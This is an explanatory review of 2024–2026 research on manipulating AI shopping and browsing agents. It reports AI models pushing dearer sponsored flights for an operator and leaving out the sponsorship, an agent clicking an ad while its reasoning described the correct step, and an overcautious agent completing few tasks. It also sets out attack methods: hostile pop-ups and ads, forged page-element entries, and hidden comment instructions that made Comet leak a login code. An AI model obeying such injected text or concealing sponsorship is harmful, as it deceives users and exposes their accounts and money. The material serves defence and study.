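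When shown two identical listings, the models picked the first about 86% of the time. In a separate exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first of two neutral listings in only 21% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4 had favoured the top of the text list in ACES, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the reversal to the newer version.

Praise does the user no harm if both tools can do the job, so Wang put the praise on a tool that could not. When that tool covered the wrong region or language, neither model ever picked it. When its numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised nano's rate of picking it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. Nano did worst with a 300 MB file, where one tool was limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. It chose the 5 MB tool in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it. Nano did better when the numbers were in the same unit and far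 apart, as with an email to 120 recipients and a tool limited to three.

On these numeric tasks, nano chose correctly 49% of the time when it read prose containing praise, 84% when it read ordinary prose without praise, and 88% when the limits were listed as separate fields with no sales text. Most of the gain from 49% to 88% therefore came from removing the praise.

The exploratory test also tried a "Sponsored" label on the listing with more sales talk. Four of the five models picked that listing less often, by 26 to 34 points, while DeepSeek-V3 barely changed. The effect was much larger than in ACES, where the label would lower a product's chance of being picked by Gemini from 50% to about 43%, possibly because the two tools had the same function and gave the models little else to compare, whereas the ACES products also differed in price, rating and reviews. A general warning in the system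 prompt that some tools were commercial partners changed only Claude's choices, by 12 points.

Persuasive wording also affects larger models and choices outside tool registries. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that persuasive phrases added to worse options could sway capable models, including DeepSeek-R1, when they chose among academic papers, products or job candidates. In ACES, another language model rewrote one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini.

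### Shops designed to steer

The shop has more control than any single seller because it decides the order of the results, when the full price appears and which boxes are already ticked. Designs that use this control against the customer are called dark patterns. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) found agents to be "strongly biased choosers", even though agents don't share the limits of attention and memory that usually explain why such designs work on people.

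Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026), in *CAVEAT*, tested current agents on nine mock marketplaces, including shops for groceries, trainers and short-term lodging. Each task had exactly one best product. The user might want the cheapest laptop that met certain requirements, for example. Every marketplace came in a neutral version and a version that steered the agent in eight ways:

- sponsored placement
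- search ranking that favours the platform's preferred products
- drip pricing, which reveals necessary costs only late in the purchase
- discounts and reference prices
- preselected extras and bundles
- scarcity and popularity cues
- ratings, reviews and trust badges
- extra effort to reach some options

Both versions of the page had the same products and prices, and neither contained anything false. Across five model families, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of steered ones. The strongest model in that comparison, GPT-5.6-Sol at low reasoning effort, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%.

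The researchers also tested the eight mechanisms one at a time in the general retail shop. GPT-5.6-Sol, again at low effort, had bought the best product in every neutral run. Sponsored placement alone lowered this rate to 63.3%, preferential ranking to 75.0% and drip pricing to 83.3%. Each of the other five lowered it by 1.7 to 10 percentage points. All eight together lowered it to 51.7%, not much below the rate for sponsored placement alone.

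A further test moved one inferior product from its normal place to a sponsored slot near the top. In the lower position, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. In the sponsored slot, they opened it in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. The slot therefore did more than get the product noticed, since agents had already been viewing and rejecting it in most runs.

This is consistent with ACES if the effects of position and label are considered separately. ACES found a penalty for adding the word "Sponsored" to a product that stayed in the same position. Li and colleagues moved the product, as a real ad does, and the effect of the move far outweighed any penalty for being advertised.

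With all eight mechanisms on, raising GPT-5.6-Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate in the retail shop from 51.7% to 90.0%. Newer models also did better than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which never found the best product at low effort. But the improvement from more reasoning depended on the shop being small, with about 70 products per task. In a shop with 2,112 products over 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6-Sol at high effort bought the best product in 90% of neutral runs and in none of 50 steered runs. In the steered runs, it always stopped on the first page and bought a product that met the user's requirements but was not the best.

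The ranking of the mechanisms is probably more informative than the overall drop. The figures do not estimate how often agents fail in real shops, because the steered marketplaces never favoured the best product, so steering could only do harm, and because few real shops would use all eight mechanisms at full strength.

That ranking matches the results from the news site's cookie notices, *SusBench*, and Shi and colleagues' shop. Agents seem fairly good at recognizing pushy language and much worse at noticing what a page omits or reveals late. When only drip pricing was on, the smaller GPT-5.6-Terra, at low effort, bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 runs, each time the one whose full price appeared late.

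An agent's idea of what its user wants can also change without any influence from the shop. In the large shop, Li and colleagues asked for a product that was good on two features and changed only the order in which the request mentioned them. Among the products it had inspected, GPT-5.6-Sol usually bought the one that was best on the feature mentioned first, in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. It explained that the user wanted to prioritize that feature, though the user had not said so. A shop might exploit the same weakness by making one feature more prominent than another.

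### When the agent's operator takes the commission

So far the agent has had no reason to favour the advertiser. But if the operator, the company that deploys the agent and writes its standing instructions, earns money from certain sales, it can instruct the agent to promote those products. The advertiser then does not need to persuade the agent.

In a second paper, *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), Wadi and Ma varied whom the agent worked for, as Li (2026) notes in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. According to the paper's subtitle, "Role Assignment Induces Sponsorship Bias in LLM Recommenders". If so, an agent's treatment of sponsored options depends partly on whom it is told to work for, and the operator writes that instruction.

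*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants for a company that earned commission from some airlines. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour those airlines but did not order them to. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

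In another test, the user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and many models brought up a sponsored flight anyway. GPT-5.1 with reasoning did so in 93 to 94% of runs, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in every run. A judge model then checked whether the reply disclosed the sponsorship. The table shows the results of both tests, with ranges where the published rates vary by the user's apparent wealth and the model's reasoning.

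| Model | Recommended the dearer sponsored flight | Left out the sponsorship when raising a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

Across all models, sponsorship went undisclosed 65% of the time on average. Of these five, Claude 4.5 Opus was the least likely to push the expensive flight, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok was the most likely both to push the expensive flight and to disclose sponsorship. Ranking these two models by their recommendations alone would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by disclosure.

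Wu and colleagues call the omission "concealment", which may imply more intent than the data can show, because the judge checked only whether a reply left out the sponsorship. Most of the newer models nearly always disclosed another unwelcome fact, the price, and no model lied about a flight. The motive makes little difference to the user, since a traveller who doesn't know that the assistant earns commission has no reason to trust its advice less.

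The models also recommended the expensive sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off (64% of the time) than to users who seemed poorer (49%). The flight had no stated advantage to justify its price for either group, although overpaying does hurt a richer traveller less. The size of the commission affected recommendations less consistently than the cost to the user did, so most models were not simply maximizing the company's income.

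Many models recommended the sponsored flight less often when the researchers told them to consider only the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often still recommended it more than 90% of the time. Changing the form of the answer may work better. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that a thirty-token request from the user removed the preference for sponsored products in every one. The request did not work when the sponsored product would itself harm the user, because comparing options helps little in that case. Wu and colleagues had tested this case with predatory loans, which GPT-5.1 recommended 71% of the time.

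An operator can also influence a choice before the agent recommends anything. Li built a small simulation in which one model generates a question for a shopper and a second model, which has no information about sponsorship, recommends one of two products. If the sponsored headphones have a long battery life and the rival pair is more comfortable, the question can be about battery life and leave out comfort. The shopper answers truthfully, and the second model's recommendation is reasonable given that answer. In 40 test cases, this raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. The shopper ended up worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

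GPT-6 Sol, the model asking the questions, biased them only when explicitly told to leave out the rival product's strength. Telling it that the platform benefited from one product but that it should stay helpful had no effect. The shoppers and their preferences were also artificial. Still, the result shows how hard such influence would be to detect. A judge model examined 20 of the conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer. The bias was in the question, and only a check for what the assistant had failed to ask about revealed it.

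When a user talks to an assistant directly, the operator can also use the assistant to persuade the user. Li describes two experiments with 2,012 people choosing an eBook, in which an AI assistant that actively promoted sponsored titles sold far more of them than ordinary sponsored placement in search results did. An agent that shops alone does not give the operator this opportunity, but the user is also not there to question a recommendation they might have doubted.

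### Whether avoiding ads helps the user

In ACES, an agent's penalty against sponsored products could only hurt the user, because the researchers assigned the sponsored label at random and it therefore carried no information about the product. An agent with Gemini's coefficients would favour an unsponsored lamp over an identical sponsored one that was 10% cheaper, and the user would pay the difference.

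Outside the experiment, a sponsored label may give a buyer reason to trust an item's position less, because payment helped put it there. A seller may also raise its price to cover the cost of the ad, but a sensible agent would already account for the higher price and need not penalize the product again for the label. Neither point is a reason to think less of the product once the agent has its price, rating and specifications. The best response would be to ignore both the label and the paid position, and compare the product with the others.

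Agents with a strong position bias can't do that, and for them the label penalty may be a useful but crude correction. The penalty is about the right size for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it offsets most of the gain from moving up one row, but it is far too small for Claude Sonnet 4.

The benefit of skipping sponsored items depends on how often they are the best choice, and the experiments' designs fixed that frequency. In CAVEAT, the favoured products were never the best, so an agent that skipped them all would have lost nothing. In Li's simulation, the sponsored product was the best option in 16 of 40 cases, and an agent following the same rule would have missed it each time. None of these experiments measured how often sponsored items are the best choice in real shops, which presumably varies a good deal between shops.

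The penalty also gives sellers a reason to hide the label. If Gemini picks a product 10% of the time without the label and 7.9% with it, a seller who keeps the paid position but drops the label gains about 27% in sales. Honest advertisers lose sales, and the more strongly agents react to the label, the more sellers gain by hiding it. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) note in *Ads for Agents* that the US Federal Trade Commission requires clear and conspicuous disclosure and the EU's Digital Services Act requires each ad to be identified as one, but only 9.3% of the ads they found in tool results carried an explicit sponsored label.

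A seller can avoid the sponsored-label penalty without breaking any rule by spending its advertising money on rewriting its product description for agents, since the rewrite carries no label. In ACES, the average rewrite gained at least as many percentage points of market share as the label takes from a product with a 10% share. The "Overall Pick" badge more than doubled a typical product's chance of being chosen with Claude Sonnet 4 and quadrupled it with Gemini, because the agents trusted the shop's endorsement. A shop could sell that badge or give it to the products with the highest margins. Either could help a product far more than a sponsored slot in the same position, and the agent would see no sponsored label to penalize.

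## Experiments with ads written to hijack the agent

A hostile advertiser may want an agent to open a fake login page, download a file or change an account setting. The first step is usually to get the agent to click. Researchers have tested agents with pop-ups and ads written to get those clicks since 2024. Most of their headline figures are click rates for models that are now old.

### Pop-ups that repeat the user's request

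In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) used two standard test environments for agents, VisualWebArena (a set of mock websites) and OSWorld (a simulated desktop computer). They chose 72 easy tasks from VisualWebArena and 50 from OSWorld, and drew a pop-up on the agent's screen wherever there was room for one.

The pop-up's headline summarized the user's own request, which made it look relevant. Below it was an instruction specifying exactly where to click, and a banner reading "OK" made the image look like a button. Agents that also read the accessibility tree got a text description repeating the headline and the instruction.

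Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clicked the pop-ups in an average of 86% of the steps where one was on the screen. When this rate is low, the share of tasks with at least one click can be much higher. In one variant with a warning in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo clicked in only 10.4% of these steps but at least once in 44% of tasks.

Task success fell from 34.7% to 18.5% on average, a relative drop of 47%. Most of the loss was on OSWorld, where success fell from about 25% to 5%. On VisualWebArena, it fell from 53% to 46%. The test software ignored clicks on the pop-up, so each click used up one of the agent's steps but did no other damage. More than half of the VisualWebArena tasks needed five steps or fewer, and agents were allowed 30. OSWorld agents had only 15 steps and often ran out.

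The attacker in this experiment knew the user's request and could place the pop-up anywhere with enough space, advantages that an advertiser lacks. Zhang, Yu and Yang removed some of these advantages to see which ones mattered. The table shows how often the agent clicked when the headline changed.

| Headline | GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld, plain screenshot | GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld, numbered boxes | GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, numbered boxes |
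|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the user's request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Fake virus alert | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Guess at the request, based on the screen | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |

On the websites, the setting closest to online advertising, the attack almost stopped working when the attacker didn't know the user's request. The 86% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well a stranger's ad would work. Against the agent that worked from plain screenshots, the attack also depended on giving the exact position to click. Its success rate fell from 93.3% to 11.3% when the instruction said only to click "here".

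An advertising label gave only limited protection. When the banner read "ADVERTISEMENT" instead of "OK", click rates stayed above 55% in all three settings, and real labels are usually much smaller. The written message clearly accounted for most of the clicks, because agents clicked blank pop-ups in under 4% of steps.

The agents wrote out their reasoning before each action, often mentioning the pop-up's coordinates or headline. But in some runs the agent described the correct next step and then clicked the pop-up anyway. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed those clicks.

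### An advertiser who knows nothing about the agent

In *AdInject*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker roughly the powers of an ad buyer. The attacker doesn't know which agent will visit the page or what its user wants, and can't test the ad on the agent beforehand. The ad may contain text, an image and a link, but no code, so a click can only open another page.

The researchers designed their ad so that the agent would see clicking it as a necessary part of its task. They made the ad look like an obstacle in front of the page's content and presented its link as the way to remove the obstacle. This approach requires no knowledge of the user's request, since nearly every web task involves reading the page.

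A mock ad server inserted the ad into each page as real page elements, so it appeared in the accessibility tree as well as in screenshots. Wang and colleagues ran 72 VisualWebArena tasks three times each and showed the ad once per run. They counted any click on the ad as a successful attack. The table shows the attack success rate and the agent's success at its own task.

| Model and input | Clicked the ad | Task success without the ad | Task success with the ad |
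|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 73.2% | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4o, tree and screenshot | 93.5% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| GPT-4o, numbered boxes | 94.0% | 25.9% | 18.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, accessibility tree | 37.9% | 20.4% | 30.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tree and screenshot | 66.7% | 33.3% | 45.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, numbered boxes | 53.2% | 20.8% | 16.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accessibility tree | 31.5% | 34.3% | 30.6% |
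| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tree and screenshot | 67.1% | 37.0% | 33.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, numbered boxes | 39.8% | 24.1% | 16.7% |

Every model clicked the ad more often when it received a screenshot and the tree than when it received only the tree. The ad's wording was the same in both cases, so its appearance probably added to its effect.

The researchers also ran 43 browser tasks on OSWorld, split into two groups. GPT-4o clicked the ad in 78 to 96% of runs, depending on the group and the form of input. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained to operate graphical interfaces, clicked it in 22% of runs in one group and 24% in the other. Wang and colleagues speculate that it stays on task better than general-purpose models do.

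### Why agents clicked this ad and not others

To test whether the wording mattered, Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet several comparison ads. Neither model ever clicked an ordinary coffee ad, so the clicks on the hostile ad were not due to a general tendency to click ads. Shi and colleagues similarly found that no model clicked a banner with a stock message.

A crude override, which told the agent in capital letters to drop its instructions and click, also had a 0% click rate. GPT-4o clicked on a fake virus alert in 21% of runs, and Claude did in 1%. For a pop-up headline that guessed at the user's request, the rates were 4% for GPT-4o and 3% for Claude. For the ad presented as an obstacle, they were 94% and 67%.

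These two models seem to have resisted text that told them to abandon their task but accepted text that claimed to help with it. A filter for phrases such as "ignore your instructions" would therefore miss the more effective ad. But crude overrides still work on some agents. In every run, Villa and Tan's agent, which used a small 2026 model, clicked a pop-up containing such an override.

Wang and colleagues then had a language model guess from a site's homepage what visitors might want to do there and work those guesses into the ad. Claude's click rate rose from 38% to 64% when it received only the accessibility tree, and from 67% to 77% when it also received a screenshot. GPT-4o's rates started much higher and rose by only six points and one point, respectively. Guessing visitors' goals had done little to increase clicks on the pop-ups on VisualWebArena, so it may help mainly when the ad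 already gives the agent a reason to click.

Size and placement also mattered. GPT-4o, using numbered boxes, clicked a pop-up covering 8% of the screen in 94% of runs. Enlarging the pop-up to 12% made no difference, but shrinking it to 4% cut the rate to 38%. The agent clicked a banner of the standard size in 77% of runs and a sidebar ad in 81%. The sidebar figure includes some pop-ups, because the researchers used one wherever a site had no sidebar. The banner figure is the best guide to an ordinary ad slot, since advertisers can buy pop-ups only where publishers sell them.

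### A finished task with a click in the middle

Task success was higher with the ad in four of the nine VisualWebArena settings and lower in five, so there is no consistent sign that the ad stopped agents from completing their tasks. A user who looked only at the result would often have had no reason to suspect anything.

The experiment made recovery easy, though. Clicking the ad closed it and left the agent on the same page, so the ad's claim was true. A real hostile ad would have opened the attacker's page, and the agent would have had to navigate back.

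*WebTrap* (2026) describes an attack, not specific to ads, that hijacks a browser agent partway through its task. In 47.6% of runs, the agent completed both the attacker's goal and the user's task. Six other attacks each achieved this in at most 17.5% of runs. Most existing attacks tell the agent to pursue the attacker's goal instead of the user's, and do not tell it to resume the user's task afterwards.

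### Telling the agent not to click

The simplest defence is a warning in the agent's prompt. Wang and colleagues tested three warnings with GPT-4o, which clicked the ad in 93.5% of runs when the prompt had none. The click rate stayed above 92% with an instruction to ignore irrelevant content, and also with an instruction not to interact with advertisements.

The third warning also told the agent specifically not to click the ad's fake close button. It reduced clicks to 57% when placed next to the user's task, but only to 89% when placed in the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. Few defenders would know the trick in advance, and an attacker could get around the warning by rewording the button.

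The general warning against ads may have failed because GPT-4o interpreted it as a reason to close ads that seemed to be in the way. A person told not to let ads distract them might well do the same. Under that interpretation, clicking the fake close button would have been consistent with the warning.

Zhang, Yu and Yang had similar results in 2024. A system prompt telling agents to ignore pop-ups made almost no difference. Also telling them to ignore on-screen instructions to click reduced the attack success rate on OSWorld from 93% to 52% with plain screenshots and from 92% to 72% with numbered boxes, but left it at 60% on VisualWebArena. This rule can also make an agent ignore useful instructions from a legitimate page.

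In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the 2024 warning on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. The warning gave no protection, as an agent working from screenshots carried out the attacker's goal in 92.0% of runs without it and 98.7% with it.

### Getting the ad onto a real page

AdInject delivered its ads through a mock server instead of a real advertising platform. The server connected to the browser's debugging interface and inserted the ad into every page the agent opened. The ads copied three display formats from Google AdSense but did not go through an auction or review.

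Wang and colleagues argue that ad platforms are fairly lenient because they profit from advertisers, but acknowledge that moderation might block a malicious ad. An ad that pretends to be a notice from the page is likely to be rejected, at least if a person reviews it. These experiments don't measure how many such ads would get through, so they don't show how often an agent would encounter one.

An ad that looks more ordinary might be more likely to hijack the agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes fake cookie notices hidden inside two common types of banner, one of which lets the advertiser supply only an image and a link. Agents often have to deal with a cookie notice before they can use a European site, so they look for one. If the agent finds the fake notice first and clicks it, the click takes it to the attacker's page.

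*MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also confined the attacker to an ad-sized space, about 300 pixels square. The attack made small, calculated changes to the picture in that space until the model responded with the action the attacker wanted, so the picture needed no readable command. On 163 tasks with four small open models, the agent named the attacker's chosen action as its next step in 95 to 98% of cases, and then picked the matching button or link in 70 to 97%.

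Dai and colleagues also ran the 2024 pop-up attack in the same test. The models named the attacker's action in only 15 to 29% of cases and picked the right element in fewer than 10%. When 30 people compared the new images with images from five other attacks, they nearly always judged the one from the other attack to be malicious.

An ordinary-looking picture seems more likely to pass a platform's review than a fake warning. But the attacker needs full access to the model's internal calculations, and each picture took about an hour to make. The researchers did not show that the pictures work on closed models such as GPT or Claude, whose internals outsiders cannot access.

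### From a click to harm

Wang and colleagues stopped at the first click because they considered it the hardest part. Once the agent is on a page the attacker controls, they reason, misleading it further should be relatively simple. They did not test this. The chance that a hostile ad harms a user depends on three things:

P(harm) = P(ad reaches the page) × P(click, if it does) × P(harmful act, if the agent clicks)

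AdInject measured only whether agents clicked an ad. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether they clicked and whether they then did something the user had not requested, such as sending a message. The tests used nine mock websites, including copies of Walmart, Slack and GitHub. The ads offered a shortcut or an assistant for the user's task. Clicking one took the agent to another page on the same site, which contained text meant to persuade it to take the unrequested action. Software then checked the state of the website to see whether the agent had done so.

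The last column of the table is calculated from the other two, on the assumption that every harmful act followed a click.

| Model | Clicked the ad | Completed the attacker's goal | Goals completed per click |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 29.3% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0% | 8.3% | 14% |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 55.9% | 38.1% | 68% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 54.3% | 6.6% | 12% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 34.8% | 14.1% | 41% |
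| Qwen3-VL | 15.0% | 1.7% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0% |

The first four models clicked at nearly the same rate, but GLM-5V-Turbo completed the attacker's goal almost six times as often as GLM-4.6V-Flash. Counting only clicks would make these models look about equally safe.

If an agent carried out 10,000 tasks and met a hostile ad in 1% of them, it would see 100 such ads. The 1% is invented because no one has measured the real rate. GPT-4o would click about 56 of the ads and complete the attacker's goal 29 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would click 58 and complete the goal eight times. If ad review kept out nine in ten of these ads, completed goals would fall to about three for GPT-4o and one for Claude. A 94% click rate alone isn't enough to tell which of these cases applies.

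Not all the goals completed in this experiment were serious. About a third of the goals in Huang and colleagues' collection involved only browsing or navigation, such as reaching a particular page. However, the agents could not leave the website, so the test excluded outside phishing pages.

The 2026 benchmark by Zhang, Zhong and colleagues used ordinary-looking pop-ups that asked the agent to prove it was human, sign in or grant a permission. An attacker could place these in an ad slot, and a screenshot would not reveal where the button led. Nearly every diversion led to harm. With no defence, an agent that saw both a screenshot and a list of page elements always reached the attacker's page when there was one, and interacted with it in 85% of runs. Over all runs, including those in which the button directly downloaded a file, the agent completed the attacker's goal in 89%.

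The set-up probably inflated these figures. Each page was a picture of a website with a pop-up on top, and the pop-up had only one button, so the agent had little else to click and no way to decline. Qwen3-VL-8B is also a small model, and a login attack counted as successful as soon as the model typed anything into the attacker's form.

The gap between diverting an agent and controlling what it does next is larger when the attacker wants something that a model treats as sensitive. *Conartist* (2026) examined an earlier attack, called StepJack, that leads an agent towards a harmful act through a series of preliminary steps. In 298 of the 401 cases where the attack reached the agent, the agent did not perform the harmful operation. An attacker who wants the agent to download a file, however, may need only the click.

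### What has changed with newer models

*SecureWebArena* (Ying, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested AdInject-style ads on nine models, with 30 tasks for each. The attack succeeded in 87% of tasks with GPT-4o, 67% with GPT-5 and 47% with Claude Sonnet 4. With the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet it succeeded in 40%, only two fewer tasks than with Sonnet 4.

UI-TARS again did well, with the attack succeeding in one task out of 30. But pop-ups succeeded in 80% of tasks with UI-TARS, 97% with GPT-5 and 93% with Claude Sonnet 4, so a model's score against one kind of hostile content is a poor predictor of how it will handle another.

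In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (April 2026), Ding, Zhai and colleagues tested another generation of models on 50 tasks, writing a misleading pop-up for each task based on its context. The attack succeeded in 94% of tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 44% with Claude 4.5 Opus. A task counted as a success for the attacker if the agent accepted the pop-up in any of three runs, which raises the rate. An agent with a 61% chance of accepting the pop-up in each run would reach 94% on this measure.

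Huang and colleagues got much better results with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which clicked hostile ads in under 4% of runs and never completed the attacker's goal. Both models clicked pop-ups in at most 5.4% of runs. The study is not an exact repeat of AdInject, but it is the closest available test of hostile ads on recent models. It suggests that the click rates from 2024 and 2025 no longer describe the leading models. Smaller and cheaper models still click often, and many agents use them.

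The same two models were less secure when the researchers added the hostile instruction to the user's own request. That attack succeeded in about a third of runs with GPT-6.1 Sol. An advertiser can't normally write in the user's prompt, but the result suggests that the models resisted instructions in page content specifically and were not immune to manipulation in general.

Low success rates can also reflect weak attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 tasks with prompt injections that were not specific to ads. The original injections succeeded in 0.5 to 4% of tasks. The researchers then made up to 64 attempts per task, revising the text in response to the agent's behaviour. Success rose from 2% to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, from 0.5% to 65% against GPT-5.5, and to between 79% and 95% against the other five models. The rates were lower for goals that required changing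 something in an application, at 8% for Sonnet 5 and 29% for GPT-5.5.

Huang and colleagues' attacker also revised its ads in response to failures, over 100 runs per website, so their low rates are not simply the result of a fixed attack. But it used a small language model for the revisions and had to stay within set templates, so a more capable attacker might do better.

It is also unclear whether an advertiser could make so many attempts. AdInject assumes that the attacker can't interact with the agent, which seems too strict for commercial products, because anyone who can use a popular agent could test an ad on a private copy of a web page before buying the ad space. The attacker would still have to guess the user's task, whereas the BrowseSafe++ attacks involved many attempts at each task.

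An agent that refuses to click may still fail to complete its user's task. In the *Conartist* tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed only 41.7% of its users' tasks overall, and none when the attack was explicit. *Conartist* attributes this to the model's caution with suspicious screens. If an agent reacts to a hostile ad in the same way, the advertiser could stop it from using a page without getting a click.

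## Attacks demonstrated on commercial browsing agents

Most of the hostile ads described above were tried on research agents and mock websites. Since 2025, security researchers have also attacked products that anyone can install, including Perplexity's Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome. In these demonstrations, they put the attack text in a product review, a Reddit comment, an embedded frame and, in one case, a whole web page, but never in a purchased ad. A review or comment is still a reasonable stand-in for an ad, because a stranger writes it and it appears on someone else's page.

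### A "Read More" button that buys

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits the way many agents number the elements on a page and doesn't need to give the agent any instructions.

When such an agent opens a page, its harness strips out the HTML tags and invisible content and makes a numbered list of the remaining buttons, links and pieces of visible text. The model receives only this list, while the harness keeps a table that matches each number to the real element. To get more reviews, the model might reply with a command to click number 7, the entry for the "Next Page" button. The harness then looks up 7 in its table and clicks that button.

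The model receives the harness's numbers and the page's words as plain text, separated only by line breaks and layout. There is good reason to trust the numbers because the harness assigns them, but third parties wrote some of the words and can imitate the same formatting in a product review.

The attacker posts a review containing text that looks like another entry in the numbered list of page elements. The fake entry describes a "Read More" button but carries the number of the shop's real "Buy Now" button. When the user asks for a summary of the reviews, the review appears to be shortened, so the model selects "Read More". The harness then clicks the button with that number, which is "Buy Now".

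Throughout the attack, the model is still working on its summary of the reviews. It wrongly treats the attacker's text as part of the harness's record of the page, whereas in an ordinary prompt injection it wrongly treats such text as an instruction.

The attacker has to know the button's number in advance, which is easy when the harness counts up from the first element. Choi and colleagues found three vulnerable products that numbered elements this way: Claude for Chrome, Google's coding agent Antigravity, which can also browse, and the open-source Nanobrowser. Antigravity's list also included screen positions, and a forged position made it click wherever the researchers chose. The attack failed on Atlas, which labels each element with a random code.

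Claude for Chrome asked the user for permission to click on the website, but it didn't name the button or give a reason. Without those details, the confirmation step was of little use, because a user who expected the agent to open a few reviews would probably have approved.

Choi and colleagues also measured how often six models from late 2025 make this mistake. They gave each model synthetic page lists in Nanobrowser's format and asked questions such as which number belonged to the Submit button. When the page text contained a forged button, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini gave the attacker's answer every time. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 93% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 60%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in 33%. These figures measure how often a model misreads a list, not how often an agent would buy something.

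The forgery doesn't have to be exact. GPT-5.2 still accepted 20 to 53% of fake entries whose punctuation differed from the real ones. Random codes like those in Atlas reduced the success rate to zero for all six models when the attacker didn't know the code. When the forgery contained the correct code, the attack worked in 60 to 100% of cases. The defense therefore depends on keeping the code secret, since it doesn't make the models any better at recognizing forgeries.

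A model can resist ordinary injections and still be vulnerable to forged data. In simulated email, chat, banking and travel tasks, injected instructions succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 0.2% of cases, while forged data succeeded in 49.1%. Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter from Meta, caught 326 of 935 ordinary injections but none of the 108 forgeries, which contained no suspicious commands. Choi and colleagues did not test GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, the two models that did very well against Huang and colleagues' hostile ads, so it is unclear whether they would also resist forged data.

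### Commands in a comment

The best-known attack on Comet is older and used plain commands. Chaikin and Sahib published it in *Agentic Browser Security* in August 2025. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser with its own AI assistant.

In one demonstration, a user opened a Reddit thread in Perplexity's Comet browser and clicked the button for summarizing the page. One comment contained instructions hidden behind Reddit's spoiler tag. Comet followed them, opening the user's Perplexity account page, copying the email address and requesting a one-time login code. It then read the code in the user's Gmail, which was already logged in, and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. The attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

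The user did nothing after the first click, and a request to summarize a page gives an agent little reason to open an email account. According to Chaikin and Sahib, the attack worked because Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing that text from the user's request. Iqbal notes that hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments have also led agents to leak credit card numbers.

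### From the frame to the page around it

Unlike comments, which are part of the page itself, many banners sit in a frame from another origin. To test whether text in such frames reaches the model, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington wrote on a test page that Alice likes cats and, in a frame on that page, that she likes horses. They asked each agent which animals Alice likes.

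Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Comet and Atlas in its agent mode all included the horses. Brave's Leo, Microsoft's Copilot in Edge, Firefox's AI mode and Atlas in its ordinary mode did not. These less exposed agents also have fewer capabilities. For example, Firefox's could only summarize the page's main text.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner showed that a page could use Atlas's agent to steal data from a frame inside it, and that a frame could use the agent to steal content from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying, because frames from other sites rarely contain private data, whereas the page around an ad may be the user's inbox. The University of Washington's news release gives the example of an ad on an email site stealing information from the user's emails. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could also read a password that the page displayed only as dots.

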